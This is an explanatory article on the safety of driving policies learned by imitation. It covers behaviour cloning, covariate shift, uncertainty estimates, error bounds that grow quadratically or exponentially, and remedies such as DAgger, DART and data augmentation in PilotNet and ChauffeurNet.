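# Safety of driving policies learned by imitation: staying near the expert and bounding the remaining discrepancy

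## Learning to drive from demonstrations

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task from recordings of an expert. In driving, the expert is usually a human driver and sometimes a program, such as an optimising controller. The result is a policy, a learned rule that turns what the car observes into an action, such as a steering angle, or into a planned path. Engineers have trained cars this way since around 1990 because they don't have to write rules for every kind of road. The safety problem is that no policy copies its expert exactly, and a car that steers slightly wrong can end up in situations the expert never showed.

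### A lane-keeping example

In a simple example, a car on an empty road only has to stay in its lane. The state is the full description of the car's situation: its distance from the lane centre, its heading, its speed and the curve of the road ahead. The car has no direct access to the state, only to an observation, here a picture from a camera behind the windshield. The action is a steering command, which *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) expresses as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. A straight course then has the value 0 instead of an infinite radius. The expert drives for some hours while a computer records each picture with the steering command given at that instant.

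Behaviour cloning, the simplest and most widely used form of imitation learning, treats this log as an ordinary supervised-learning problem. For N logged pairs of state $s_i$ and expert action $a_i$, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, define the loss as the average penalty over the log:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{\ell(\pi_\theta(s_1),\,a_1) + \ell(\pi_\theta(s_2),\,a_2) + \dots + \ell(\pi_\theta(s_N),\,a_N)}{N}$$

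Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$, and $\ell$ is a penalty for differing from the expert. For steering, the penalty is typically the squared difference. For a choice among a few discrete actions, it is cross-entropy, which is large when the policy gave the expert's choice a low probability. The symbol $s_i$ stands loosely for whatever the policy receives as input, including camera images. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the loss small.

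The loss sums only over states that the expert visited. A good driver stays near the lane centre, so the log holds thousands of pictures from there and almost none from a metre to the left with the car pointing at the verge. When the policy drives, its own actions determine which states it meets, and some of these will be unlike those in the log. This difference between the states in training and the states the policy meets when driving is called covariate shift. The loss does not directly constrain what the policy does in states missing from the log, so one error can lead to a less familiar state and further errors.

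Two measures of imperfect copying should not be confused. Discrepancy is the distance between the policy's action and the expert's action in the same state. Deviation is the distance between the path the car takes and the path the expert would have taken. Suppose the expert drives straight for 50 metres, so every logged action is a curvature of 0. One policy always outputs a curvature of 0.001 per metre to the left, a turn with a radius of one kilometre. Another outputs the same curvature but switches between left and right every metre. On the expert's log, both have a discrepancy of 0.001 per metre in every frame, and so the same loss. After 50 metres of driving, the constant turn puts the car 1.25 metres to the left, enough to carry it over the line of an ordinary lane, while the alternating policy puts it about 2.5 centimetres off the expert's path.

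The weakness of open-loop testing is that the log alone cannot distinguish these two policies. An open-loop test feeds recorded observations to the policy and compares its outputs with what the expert did. The next image comes from the expert's drive, however bad the policy's outputs are. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives in a simulator or on a road, and its actions affect what it observes next. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, acknowledge that open-loop errors are easy to compute on a large scale and to reproduce. But they say these errors often don't measure collision avoidance, compliance with traffic rules or recovery from the policy's own mistakes, and they regard a good open-loop score on its own as limited evidence of safe driving.

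### ALVINN and PilotNet

The first well-known learned driving system was trained on computer-generated pictures of roads, not on a human's driving. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network, 1988) describes a small neural network at Carnegie Mellon University that steered a converted Chevrolet van using a coarse camera image and a laser range finder. It learned from 1,200 pictures, each labelled with the curvature, calculated from geometry, that would bring the van to the road centre seven metres ahead. The pictures showed the road from many positions and angles, so the training set included examples of recovery. The network then drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. Pomerleau already planned to train on a human driver's steering, but he warned that examples of accurate driving alone would not be enough, because the network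 also needed examples of returning to the road centre after a mistake.

Pomerleau described his solution two years later in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990). In this version, ALVINN learned from a person who drove the van for about five minutes. Software shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, in which the van appeared to be up to 1.25 metres to one side and rotated by up to 6 degrees. For each new image, it computed the steering direction that would cancel the added shift and rotation and bring the van to the point the driver had been steering towards. The trained network drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

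One failure in the same work had a different cause. On a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right, the network learned to steer mostly by the ditch. When the van drove the other way, with the ditch on its left, it swerved from side to side. The shifted and rotated copies did not prevent this, because they all showed the ditch on the right too.

PilotNet, which NVIDIA built in 2015 and 2016 and first called DAVE-2, applied the same method with far more data and computing power. In 2016 Bojarski and colleagues started with about 72 hours of human driving and kept only the frames in which the driver was holding a lane. They trained a convolutional network, the standard type for images, to minimise squared error on 1/r. Cameras to the left and right of the central one supplied off-centre views, and image transformations supplied further shifts and all rotations. The team drew the sizes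 of these shifts and rotations from a normal distribution with twice the standard deviation measured in human drivers. They labelled each altered image with the steering that would return the car to the desired position and heading within two seconds.

The rotations were essential. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes an early test on a small wheeled robot whose network had been trained only on shifted images. The robot followed a path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off. After the team added rotated images to the training data, the robot could drive on the path.

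ALVINN (1990) and PilotNet both used a steering formula to label off-centre images, and no human had shown what to do from those positions. This method relies on the formula matching what the expert would have done, and it covers only the shifts and rotations its designers thought of. In DAgger, the expert provides these labels instead.

NVIDIA tested PilotNet in closed loop before it went on the road. A simulator took recorded video, applied the policy's steering to a model of the car, and warped the next frame to show the view from the resulting position. Whenever the simulated car was more than one metre from the lane centre, the simulator recorded a human intervention and reset the car. The team counted each intervention as six seconds of human driving and defined autonomy as the remaining percentage of the time, so ten interventions in 600 seconds gave 90%. On the road, a typical drive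 from the team's office reached about 98%. If takeovers there also lasted six seconds, they happened about once every five minutes.

The simulator and the training data both warped images as if the world were flat, which bends poles, trees and other cars. In 2020 Bojarski and colleagues pointed out that a network could learn to use these distortions, instead of the road, to estimate the car's offset, and reported a case in which optimising for the simulator made real driving worse. Human drivers also wander around the lane centre with a standard deviation of about 20 centimetres, and training on the human's own path together with the warped images had given poor driving on the road. The later PilotNet therefore learned from a centreline that human labellers had marked. It could steer about 500 kilometres of highway on average before a human had to take over, compared with about 10 for the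 early version.

### How driving policies train in 2025 and 2026

The later PilotNet also stopped producing a steering angle, since the same angle leads to different paths depending on the car, the road surface and the sideways slope of the road. Its output was a path, with training labels of 100 points one metre apart, and a separate controller steered the car along it. Much of the field has moved the same way. Rahmani and colleagues write such a planner as

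$$\pi_\theta : (I, M, E) \rightarrow \tau$$

where I is the sensor input, M the map, E the car's own motion and $\tau$ a sequence of future positions. The planned path is the policy's action here. Its distance from the expert's path, planned from the same state, is still a discrepancy, and deviation arises only once the car has driven.

Imitation is still a main part of training, but rarely the only part. Many planners also learn to detect objects and predict their movement, and training adjusts these skills to improve the final plan. In some systems the expert is a program. A "teacher" policy with access to the simulator's exact state drives well, and a "student" policy with only cameras learns to copy it. Other systems continue with reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns by trial and error to earn a higher reward. Rahmani and colleagues describe one such system from the robotaxi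 company Waymo. It combined imitation with a reward signal on more than 100,000 miles of real driving data and became markedly more robust in difficult scenarios.

The newest designs use methods from generative AI. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, describe a turn towards diffusion models, which refine random noise step by step into a path; multimodal language models; and world models, which predict how a scene will develop. They still list covariate shift among the structural limits of imitation, along with costly and sometimes poor demonstrations and the scarcity of dangerous events in the data. Part of their answer is to choose training scenarios by a score that adds up physical risk, distance from the existing data and the model's epistemic uncertainty.

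### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, and more data would reduce it. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal, 2018) gives the example of a policy trained only on highways that receives a picture of a dirt track. The policy still returns a steering angle, but the angle alone doesn't show how uncertain the prediction is.

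Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the expert's behaviour or in the world, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. For example, if half of the recorded drives go left at a fork and half go right, a thousand more will split in much the same way. The 1988 ALVINN could output both directions at a fork, and its steering often swung between them. A network with a single steering output and a squared-error loss does worse, because its loss is lowest when it outputs the average of left and right. A new kind of input does help, and many later policies receive a navigation command such as "turn left" along with the image. The distinction matters for safety because only epistemic uncertainty is a sign that the car has left the conditions covered by its training, while aleatoric uncertainty can be high even at a fork on a familiar road.

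An ensemble estimates epistemic uncertainty with several networks. Engineers train, say, five on the same task, each from different random starting weights and sometimes on a different sample of the data. Where the data pin down the answer, the five should agree. Elsewhere nothing in the training forces them to. With M networks and their average output $\bar{a}$, the variance

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\pi_m(s) - \bar{a}\right)^2$$

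is the usual measure of doubt, the policy's estimated uncertainty about its own action. To take invented numbers, five outputs of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 degrees have a variance of 0.004. Outputs of −6, 2, 0, 9 and −5 degrees have a variance of 29.2, although their average is a calm-looking 0. The price is five times the training and five times the computation in the car. The method is also blind to errors that all five networks share, which is a real possibility when they have the same design and the same data.

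Monte Carlo dropout obtains a similar spread from one network. Dropout is a training technique that sets a random selection of the network's units to zero at each step, so that the network does not lean too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally switch it off after training. Here they leave it on and pass the same image through the network T times, each time with different units missing. The mean of the T outputs is the steering command. For a single steering value $\hat{y}$, Michelmore and colleagues estimate the variance as

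$$\mathrm{Var}(y) \approx \tau^{-1} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t^2 - \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t\right)^2$$

The constant $\tau^{-1}$ depends on training settings and is the same for every image, so only the spread of the outputs distinguishes a familiar image from an unfamiliar one. Michelmore and colleagues ran 128 passes per image on a desktop computer and kept up with a simulator that sent about six frames per second.

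A Bayesian neural network builds the uncertainty into the weights. An ordinary network has one number for each weight $w$. A Bayesian one has a probability distribution, which starts as a broad assumption $p(w)$ and narrows as data D arrive, according to Bayes' rule: $p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\,p(w)$. The prediction averages over all the weights that remain plausible:

$$p(a \mid s, D) = \int p(a \mid s, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw$$

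If many different sets of weights fit the training data equally well but steer differently in a new state, the predicted actions spread out. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network with hundreds of thousands of weights. A common shortcut gives each weight its own bell curve, trains the centre and width of each curve, then draws a few dozen sets of weights and compares their outputs. This needs about twice as many trained parameters and tends to understate the uncertainty because it ignores how the weights depend on one another. Monte Carlo dropout also approximates this Bayesian averaging, with little computation.

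### Four views of the safety claim

Researchers disagree about how to justify the claim that an imperfect copy of a driver is safe. Some rely on training, and want the policy to learn from the states it will itself reach. Others accept that some states will always be unfamiliar to the policy, so they let it act only in familiar ones and leave the expert or a fallback in control everywhere else. A third group, from control theory, tries to prove that a car will remain in a safe set, for example in its lane and clear of obstacles, if its discrepancy stays under a known bound. A fourth group distrusts all such arguments based on the system's internal workings and claims only what driving trials show, for the distances and roads they covered.

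## How a small error grows into a large deviation

Behaviour cloning keeps the discrepancy small only on the states the expert visited. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived a worst-case bound on the total error such a policy can accumulate when it drives by itself. The bound grows with the square of the length of the drive, and later theory on compounding error builds on this result.

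### The quadratic bound

Suppose a drive lasts T steps and each step has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 0 while the car is in its lane and 1 while it is outside. On the expert's states, the policy chooses a different action from the expert's with an average probability of e per step. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of the policy and $J(\pi^*)$ that of the expert. The bound, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it, is

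$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 e$$

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) supplies the ingredients of a short proof for a deterministic policy and expert, meaning that the state fully determines the action each one takes. Suppose two identical cars start from the same spot in the same traffic, one driven by the expert and one by the policy.

1. Until the policy first differs from the expert, both cars pass through the same states. Up to that moment the policy meets only expert states, where its average error rate is e.
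2. The chance of at least one error in T steps cannot exceed the sum of the chances at the single steps, which is Te.
3. After the first error, the car may be in a state the expert never showed. Nothing limits the policy's errors there, so the proof allows for the worst: a cost of 1 at every step, against 0 for the expert. The extra cost of the drive is then at most T.
4. An extra cost of at most T, with a probability of at most Te, gives an expected extra cost of at most T²e.

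At ten steps per second, T = 600 is one minute of driving. With e = 0.001, the chance of an error during that minute is at most 0.6, and the bound allows 0.6 × 600 = 360 bad steps out of 600. If each error affected only the step on which it happened, the expected number of bad steps would be 0.6.

Ross and colleagues call the bound tight because some problems do have this quadratic growth. Reaching the full 360 requires an extreme case, such as a policy with a 60% chance of error at the first step and none afterwards. Its average error rate is also 0.001, and if the car never recovers, it spends on average 0.6 × 600 = 360 steps in trouble. If the risk is the same at every step and the car still never recovers, the expected number is about 149. Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. It receives the correct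 previous item in training but its own last prediction in use. Their formula gives an expected 126 or so mistakes out of 600.

The bound requires e to be too small for it to serve as the basis of a safety claim. To keep the expected extra cost below a single step, e would have to be below 1 in 360,000 for the one-minute drive and below 1 in 1.3 billion for an hour's drive. The requirement is this strict because the third step of the proof does not allow for recovery. DAgger, which trains on states the policy itself reaches, reduces the growth in extra cost to linear in T when the expert can recover quickly from the policy's mistakes.

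### A one-line model of the car

Errors in steering are usually small and present all the time, and a driver can undo them. A simple model of this is

$$d(t+1) = a\,d(t) + b$$

Here d(t) is the deviation in metres after t steps, starting from 0, and b is the sideways push from one step's discrepancy. The factor a is the share of the existing deviation that remains one step later. If the car steers back towards the expert's path, a is below 1. If it holds whatever offset it has, a equals 1, and if it steers further away, a is above 1. After t steps the deviation is

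$$d(t) = b\,(1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{t-1})$$

In this example, b = 0.05 m and the margin is 0.85 m, the space on each side of a 1.8 m wide car centered in a 3.5 m wide lane.

| Steps | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 m | 0.25 m | 0.31 m |
| 11 | 0.34 m | 0.55 m | 0.93 m |
| 17 | 0.42 m | 0.85 m | 2.03 m |
| 50 | 0.50 m | 2.50 m | 58 m |

With a = 0.9 the sum approaches b/(1 − a), so the deviation never exceeds 0.5 m, however long the drive. With a = 1 the car reaches the edge of the lane at step 17, and with a = 1.1 it is over the edge at step 11. (The 58 m only shows how fast the formula grows, since a real car would have hit something long before.)

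The discrepancy is the same in all three columns, and so is the open-loop score, but imitating the expert more closely helps by very different amounts. Cutting b from 0.05 m to 0.005 m lowers the ceiling on the deviation for a = 0.9 from 0.5 m to 0.05 m. For a = 1, it delays the lane departure from step 17 to step 170. For a = 1.1, it delays the departure only from step 11 to step 31, a gain of two seconds at ten steps per second.

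The model assumes that every push goes in the same direction. If the pushes went left or right at random, they would partly cancel. For a = 1, a typical deviation would then grow with the square root of the number of steps and take 289 steps to reach 0.85 m. For a = 1.1 it would take only 22 steps, because the cancelling helps little when each step amplifies the existing deviation.

A car left to itself does not return to its lane. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control*, use the standard equations for a car following a path, two of which are

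$$\dot e_y = v_y + V_x e_\psi, \qquad \dot e_\psi = r - \dot\psi_{\mathrm{des}}$$

The offset from the path is $e_y$ and the heading error, in radians, is $e_\psi$. The car moves forward at speed $V_x$, slides sideways at $v_y$ and turns at the rate r, while the road requires a turning rate of $\dot\psi_{\mathrm{des}}$. The offset appears on neither right-hand side, so a car 30 cm off its path stays 30 cm off until somebody steers. This is the case a = 1. A heading error is worse because it makes the offset grow. At 20 metres per second, a car that points one degree away from the road moves 35 cm sideways every second and covers the 0.85 m in about 2.4 seconds.

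Only steering brings a below 1, so a depends on both the car and the policy. A competent human keeps it there without thinking. A policy does so only if it has learned how to steer from off-centre positions, which are rare in the expert's log. Covariate shift can therefore affect a as well as b. Suppose that a is 0.9 within 40 cm of the expert's path, where the policy had plenty of data, and 1.1 further out, where it had almost none. With b = 0.03 m, the deviation settles at 0.3 m, so the car never leaves the 40 cm band. With b = 0.05 m, it leaves the band at step 16 and the lane at step 21. A modest increase in the discrepancy is thus enough to make a car that would have stayed in its lane for good leave it in about two seconds. In their proofs, the control theorists look for the discrepancy at which this change happens.

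The push b also varies. Vu and colleagues note that two steering errors of equal size can have very different consequences, for instance near a sharp bend. Their expert is an optimising controller that plans several steps ahead. To measure the consequences of an error, they fix the policy's steering command as the controller's first move, let the controller plan the best continuation, and record how much this worsens the plan under the controller's objective. An average discrepancy over a log does not distinguish errors with serious consequences from those with minor ones.

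### When the length of the drive drops out

Foster and colleagues showed that the T² factor in the old bound comes partly from how the bound is derived. The older analysis estimates the error per step, multiplies it by T to cover a whole drive, and multiplies again by the largest total cost, which can also be T. Each part is tight for some problem, but the combination is too pessimistic for a policy trained in the right way.

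In their own analysis, they count whole drives. Suppose a candidate policy would differ from the expert somewhere in one drive out of a hundred. The chance that 1,000 recorded drives contain no such difference is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000, whether the drives last a minute or an hour. Training that picks a policy consistent with all the recordings will almost never pick this one. A longer drive gives a policy more chances to err, but those chances also make a bad candidate easier to detect during training.

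In terms of cost, their bound for a deterministic expert is

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where n is the number of recorded drives, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies, $\delta$ the probability that the bound fails, and R the largest total cost a drive can have. The policy must come from training with the logarithmic loss, which is the cross-entropy used for discrete actions. T does not appear in the formula. If the cost counts every step outside the lane, R equals T and the bound grows linearly. If it records only whether the drive ended in a crash, R is 1 and the length of the drive drops out altogether.

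The result requires one of the candidate policies to match the expert exactly. If even the best candidate differs from the expert on a small share of steps, a term proportional to R × T × that share can return, which gives the quadratic bound again when there is a cost at every step. Foster and colleagues avoid this factor of T by using a stricter measure of mismatch that compares whole drives. The policy must also share parameters across steps, as a single network does, because separate policies for each step would make $\log|\Pi|$ grow with T.

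A third condition, that the expert is deterministic, fits human driving poorly, since people do not steer identically every time they see the same road. For an expert who varies, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n. When every step carries a penalty, the number of drives needed can then grow with T² in the worst case.

Foster and colleagues also tested how a policy's shortfall against its expert depends on the length of the run. They trained policies to copy a simulated two-legged walker and a player of the Atari game Beamrider, in runs of 50 to 500 steps. After they scaled the rewards to make the lengths comparable, the shortfall was largely independent of length, and in Beamrider it shrank slightly as the runs grew longer. They also used a toy driving task in which a car on a grid moved forward one cell per step and could stay in its lane or shift left or right to avoid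 obstacles. Performance in this task became slightly worse as the drives grew longer, which they attribute to the expert's behaviour becoming harder to represent.

They also proved that access to the expert during training brings no general improvement under their conditions. They still expect it to help in practice, and say that current theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain the instabilities practitioners see.

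Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) note in *Learning When to Stop* that such guarantees also hold only if the world responds to actions in the same way during training and in use. Their example is a car that learned on dry, sunny roads and then drives in a blizzard, where a normal turn can end in a crash. If the states the expert visits in the new conditions do not overlap with those in the old, even unlimited data from the old conditions cannot determine what the policy should do.

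### When the error grows exponentially

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) reaches a much more pessimistic result for systems whose states and actions are continuous, such as position and steering angle. The result holds even though the expert is deterministic, its actions change smoothly with the state, and the system is stable both under the expert and with no control at all. Stable here means that the effect of a disturbance shrinks at least as fast as $C\rho^t$ for some constant C and some $\rho$ below 1, which corresponds to a < 1 in the one-line model.

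The learner sees n drives by the expert and does not know how the system responds to actions. In the problems that Simchowitz and colleagues constructed, some algorithm can reduce the discrepancy on the expert's states to the order of a small number $\epsilon_n$, which shrinks as n grows. Yet for every algorithm that returns a smooth policy, deterministic or with the same random noise in every state, at least one of these problems gives an extra cost of at least

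$$C_2 \min\{1.05^{T}\epsilon_n,\; 1/(ML^2)\}$$

where $C_2$ is a constant and L and M limit how sharply the policy's actions can change with the state. The factor $1.05^T$ doubles about every 14 steps and reaches 1,000 after about 142, or 14 seconds at ten steps per second. The second term is a ceiling at which the guaranteed growth stops.

The proof centers on two systems that look identical in the expert's recordings. The state has two directions, and some of the recordings show movement along the second direction only. With one choice of the construction's parameter, any policy that copies the expert there will multiply a deviation along the first direction by 1.5 + k at each step in one system and by −0.875 + k in the other. Here k is the policy's own response to that deviation, and the recordings don't show what k should be. The deviation shrinks only if the multiplier is between −1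 and 1, which requires k to be below −0.5 in the first system and above −0.125 in the second. No value of k satisfies both conditions, and the best compromise makes deviations grow by about 19% per step in both systems.

Either system would be stable if the policy did nothing. But the policy has to copy the expert, whose recorded response cancels the coupling between the two directions that kept the first system stable. The learner therefore has to supply the missing correction without knowing which of the two corrections is right. Neither more training on the same recordings nor a different algorithm helps, unless the algorithm can interact with the system or returns a different type of policy.

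Simchowitz and colleagues ran ordinary behaviour cloning on a system of this kind. During training, the error on held-out expert data fell while the closed-loop error rose. Random actions did better than every learned policy, because the system settles by itself unless the controller interferes consistently.

Diffusion policies did better than ordinary cloning, and better still when they committed to four or eight actions at a time. Simchowitz and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. Such policies fall outside the theorem because their randomness depends on the state or because they do not react at every step, though a weaker version of the theorem covers many smooth policies with state-dependent randomness.

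They also identified conditions under which plain behaviour cloning works. If the policy and the system together are stable, the extra cost is at most $\frac{C}{1-\rho}(2 + L)$ times the total discrepancy on the expert's states. With C = 1 and $\rho$ = 0.9, the fraction is 10, the same factor that turned a push of 0.05 m into a limit of 0.5 m. It is difficult to know whether the policy makes the system stable. Another theorem shows that the bound on the extra cost grows only linearly with T if the expert stabilises the system, the policies are smooth, the expert's own states are spread widely enough around its usual path, and the training error is small enough.

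### Which assumptions suit a car

The favorable 2024 result and the unfavorable 2025 result measure error differently. The bounds of Ross and Bagnell and of Foster and colleagues count disagreements, so a disagreement of a hundredth of a degree counts as much as a turn into oncoming traffic. A policy that chooses among a few actions can agree with the expert almost always, but one that chooses a continuous steering angle almost never agrees exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues give a simple learning problem in which n examples reduce the average distance from the right answer to about 1/n, while the probability of some error stays at 1. With e = 1, the quadratic bound allows T² bad steps in a drive of T steps, so it rules nothing out. Rounding the steering angle to a fixed set of values would make exact agreement possible, but the rounding error is itself a discrepancy that the dynamics can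 magnify.

Both theories can therefore apply to the same car, at different levels. Deciding whether to take an exit or give way means choosing among a few options. Errors in such choices can be rare, but a single one can spoil the rest of the drive, so it makes sense to count disagreements with the expert. The toy car of Foster and colleagues is a problem of this type. Holding a lane involves a small discrepancy at every step, and the outcome depends on whether deviations shrink or grow.

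The exponential theorem does not strictly apply to lane-keeping, because it concerns systems that settle by themselves, and a car keeps its offset until somebody steers. Simchowitz and colleagues have a second theorem for systems that are unstable without control, where the error can double at every step whatever type of policy the learner uses. Its proof needs at least 57 state variables for a drive of 600 steps, while the steering model of Vu and colleagues has four. More importantly, both theorems assume that the learner does not know how the system responds. Engineers know which way a car moves when its wheels turn left, and Simchowitz and colleagues say that a learner with such knowledge could avoid the exponential growth by considering only policies that stabilise the system.

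That approach is harder to use when the policy steers from camera images. The engineers know how the car behaves, but they don't know what the network will output for an image taken a metre off-centre, and a wrong output there can push *a* above 1. A separate controller that follows a planned path solves part of the problem by keeping the car closer to the plan, but it cannot correct a plan that leads out of the lane.

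The most useful of these conditions for a car is probably the spread of the expert's data. Human drivers wander a little, so their logs show some correction of small offsets. But with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, an offset of 0.85 m is more than four standard deviations out, and under a normal distribution only about one frame in 50,000 would be that far out or further. A policy can therefore learn from ordinary driving to steer back from 20 or 30 centimetres, but the logs contain very little evidence about what it will do at the edge of the lane. ALVINN and PilotNet widen this spread artificially by adding shifted and rotated images.

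## First view: train the policy on the states it will reach

Researchers who hold the first view attribute compounding error mainly to missing data. They propose finding the states that the policy's own errors lead to and training the policy on what the expert would do there. In the one-line model, this affects *a* as well as *b*, because a policy that stays close to the expert in every state it reaches also corrects deviations much as the expert would.

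### DAgger

DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues published in 2011, gets the missing answers from the expert. It alternates between driving and training:

1. The expert drives, and supervised training on this log produces a first policy.
2. In round i, a mixture of the two drives. At each step the expert's action controls the car with probability $\beta_i$, and the policy's action with probability $1 - \beta_i$.
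3. For every state on these drives, the expert gives the action it would have taken, whichever of the two was in control.
4. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, and training on the whole collection produces the next policy.
5. After N rounds of steps 2 to 4, the designers keep the policy that performs best in validation.

The mixing probability $\beta$ is used because the first policies are poor and would spend much of their time in states that later policies never reach. It can, for example, halve each round or drop to 0 as soon as there is a policy. Dropping it to 0 often worked best, but halving it did slightly better in the video game Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program. Mario travelled an average distance of 3,030 with halving and 2,980 without mixing, in stages about 4,250 long. When $\beta$ fell by only a tenth each round, the expert still chose about one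 action in seven in round 20, and learning was much slower. Plain cloning did badly in this game because Mario got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching one, so the log didn't show how to get free.

The test closest to driving was a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. A human gave the correct joystick position for each image, and a linear controller learned to steer from images of 25 by 19 pixels. Cloning did not improve with more laps because the laps were all similar. DAgger's policy almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never did after 15. At about 1,000 images per lap and five images per second, 15 rounds of one lap each took roughly 50 minutes of driving.

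### What the linear bound assumes

DAgger's guarantee replaces one factor of T in the quadratic bound with a number u that describes how well the expert recovers:

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best single policy on the states from all N rounds, and O(1) is a term that does not grow with T. The number u is the most that one wrong action can add to a drive's cost if the expert takes over right after it.

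The formula comes from comparing drives in which the policy takes the first t steps and the expert takes the rest. Letting the policy drive one more step changes a single action, in a state that the policy itself has reached. If the policy and the expert agree there, the expected number of bad steps stays the same, and if they disagree, it rises by at most u. T such changes turn an all-expert drive into an all-policy drive, adding at most u times the expected number of disagreements. For the one-minute drive with T = 600 and an error rate of 0.001, if the expert needs ten steps to undo a mistake, u is 10 and the policy adds at most 6 bad steps, leaving aside the O(1) term, compared with 360 under the quadratic bound. If a single mistake can put the car in a ditch for the rest of the drive, u can be as large as 600, which raises the bound to 360 again.

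The bound also requires that one policy can match the expert on all the collected states, including those that only the early policies reached. The training method must be "no-regret", meaning that its average error over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Ross and colleagues get this property by using a strongly convex loss, which has a single bowl-shaped minimum. The kart's linear controller has such a loss, but a deep network's loss is not convex in its weights. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT (6,000 rounds in the example, ignoring constants), and faster when each round has only a few drives. The kart needed 15 rounds, so the theorem is a poor guide to how much driving is enough.

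The bound's measure of error is a greater weakness for a safety claim. Like the quadratic bound, this bound counts disagreements, so it is of little use for a continuous steering angle. A version for continuous actions limits the total discrepancy along the policy's own drives to about $T\epsilon_N$, where $\epsilon_N$ is now an average discrepancy. This is more useful than a small discrepancy on the expert's drives. But $\epsilon_N$ is still an average, so a large discrepancy in a situation that comes up once in a thousand drives hardly changes it.

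The theoretical case for DAgger is also weaker than it looked in 2011, because Foster and colleagues later removed the same factor of T from the error bound for plain cloning under certain conditions. The kart and Mario results don't depend on either theorem.

### Objections to DAgger in a real car

DAgger lets a partly trained policy drive while it collects data. In *DART*, Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) tested DAgger on a simulated humanoid that had to walk without falling. During data collection, DAgger's policies earned over 80% less reward than the expert. A fall in a simulator harms no one, but a car on a public road can't explore this way. Later variants of DAgger reduce the danger by deciding at each moment whether the policy or the expert has control.

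Labelling is also hard when the expert is a person rather than a program. Drivers normally judge how far to turn the wheel by watching the car respond and correcting as they go. In DAgger, they may instead have to turn a wheel that has no effect while the policy drives, or label recorded images afterwards. Laskey and colleagues call this tedious and cite evidence that people find it difficult. In *Safe Imitation Learning on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, Acerbo, Alirezaei and colleagues (2021) go further and rule out DAgger as impossible with their human driver. It is not impossible in general, since a human labelled the kart's images, but steering a kart at a fixed speed is much simpler than driving in traffic.

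### Recovery examples without an expert in the loop

DART keeps the expert in control but adds random noise to each command during the demonstration, so the robot drifts a little and the expert has to bring it back. The log pairs each state with the command the expert intended, without the noise. The demonstrations therefore include recoveries while the robot stays near good behaviour.

The amount of noise should match the errors that the trained policy will make. DART estimates it by training a policy on the first demonstrations and comparing its actions with the expert's. For a single steering command, the variance of the noise is

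$$\sigma^2 = c \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\hat\pi(s_t) - \pi^*(s_t)\right)^2$$

The sum is the mean squared discrepancy on the demonstrations, and c is the designers' guess at how much larger the error will be once the policy acts by itself. With a typical discrepancy of 1 degree and c = 3, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.7 degrees.

Four people used DART to teach a robot arm to push groceries aside and reach a mustard bottle. Each policy learned from 40 demonstrations. Plain cloning succeeded in 49% of trials, DART with c = 3 in 79%, and DART with stronger noise, c = 6, in 72%. Laskey and colleagues suspect that the stronger noise was too much for the human demonstrators, which matters because their theory assumes that noise does not change how the expert behaves. DART matched DAgger in four simulated walking tasks, taking a third of the computing time with the humanoid,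 while the noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5%. None of these tasks was driving, and adding steering noise to a car in traffic would itself be risky.

Waymo's *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) makes its disturbances in software after the drive. Cloning was insufficient even with about 60 days of human driving. For example, the cloned policy got stuck behind cars parked on narrow streets or hit them. The network plans two seconds of driving from a top-down map on which a perception system has drawn the road, the traffic lights and other road users. The software only has to redraw this map to show the car out of position, whereas PilotNet had to warp photographs.

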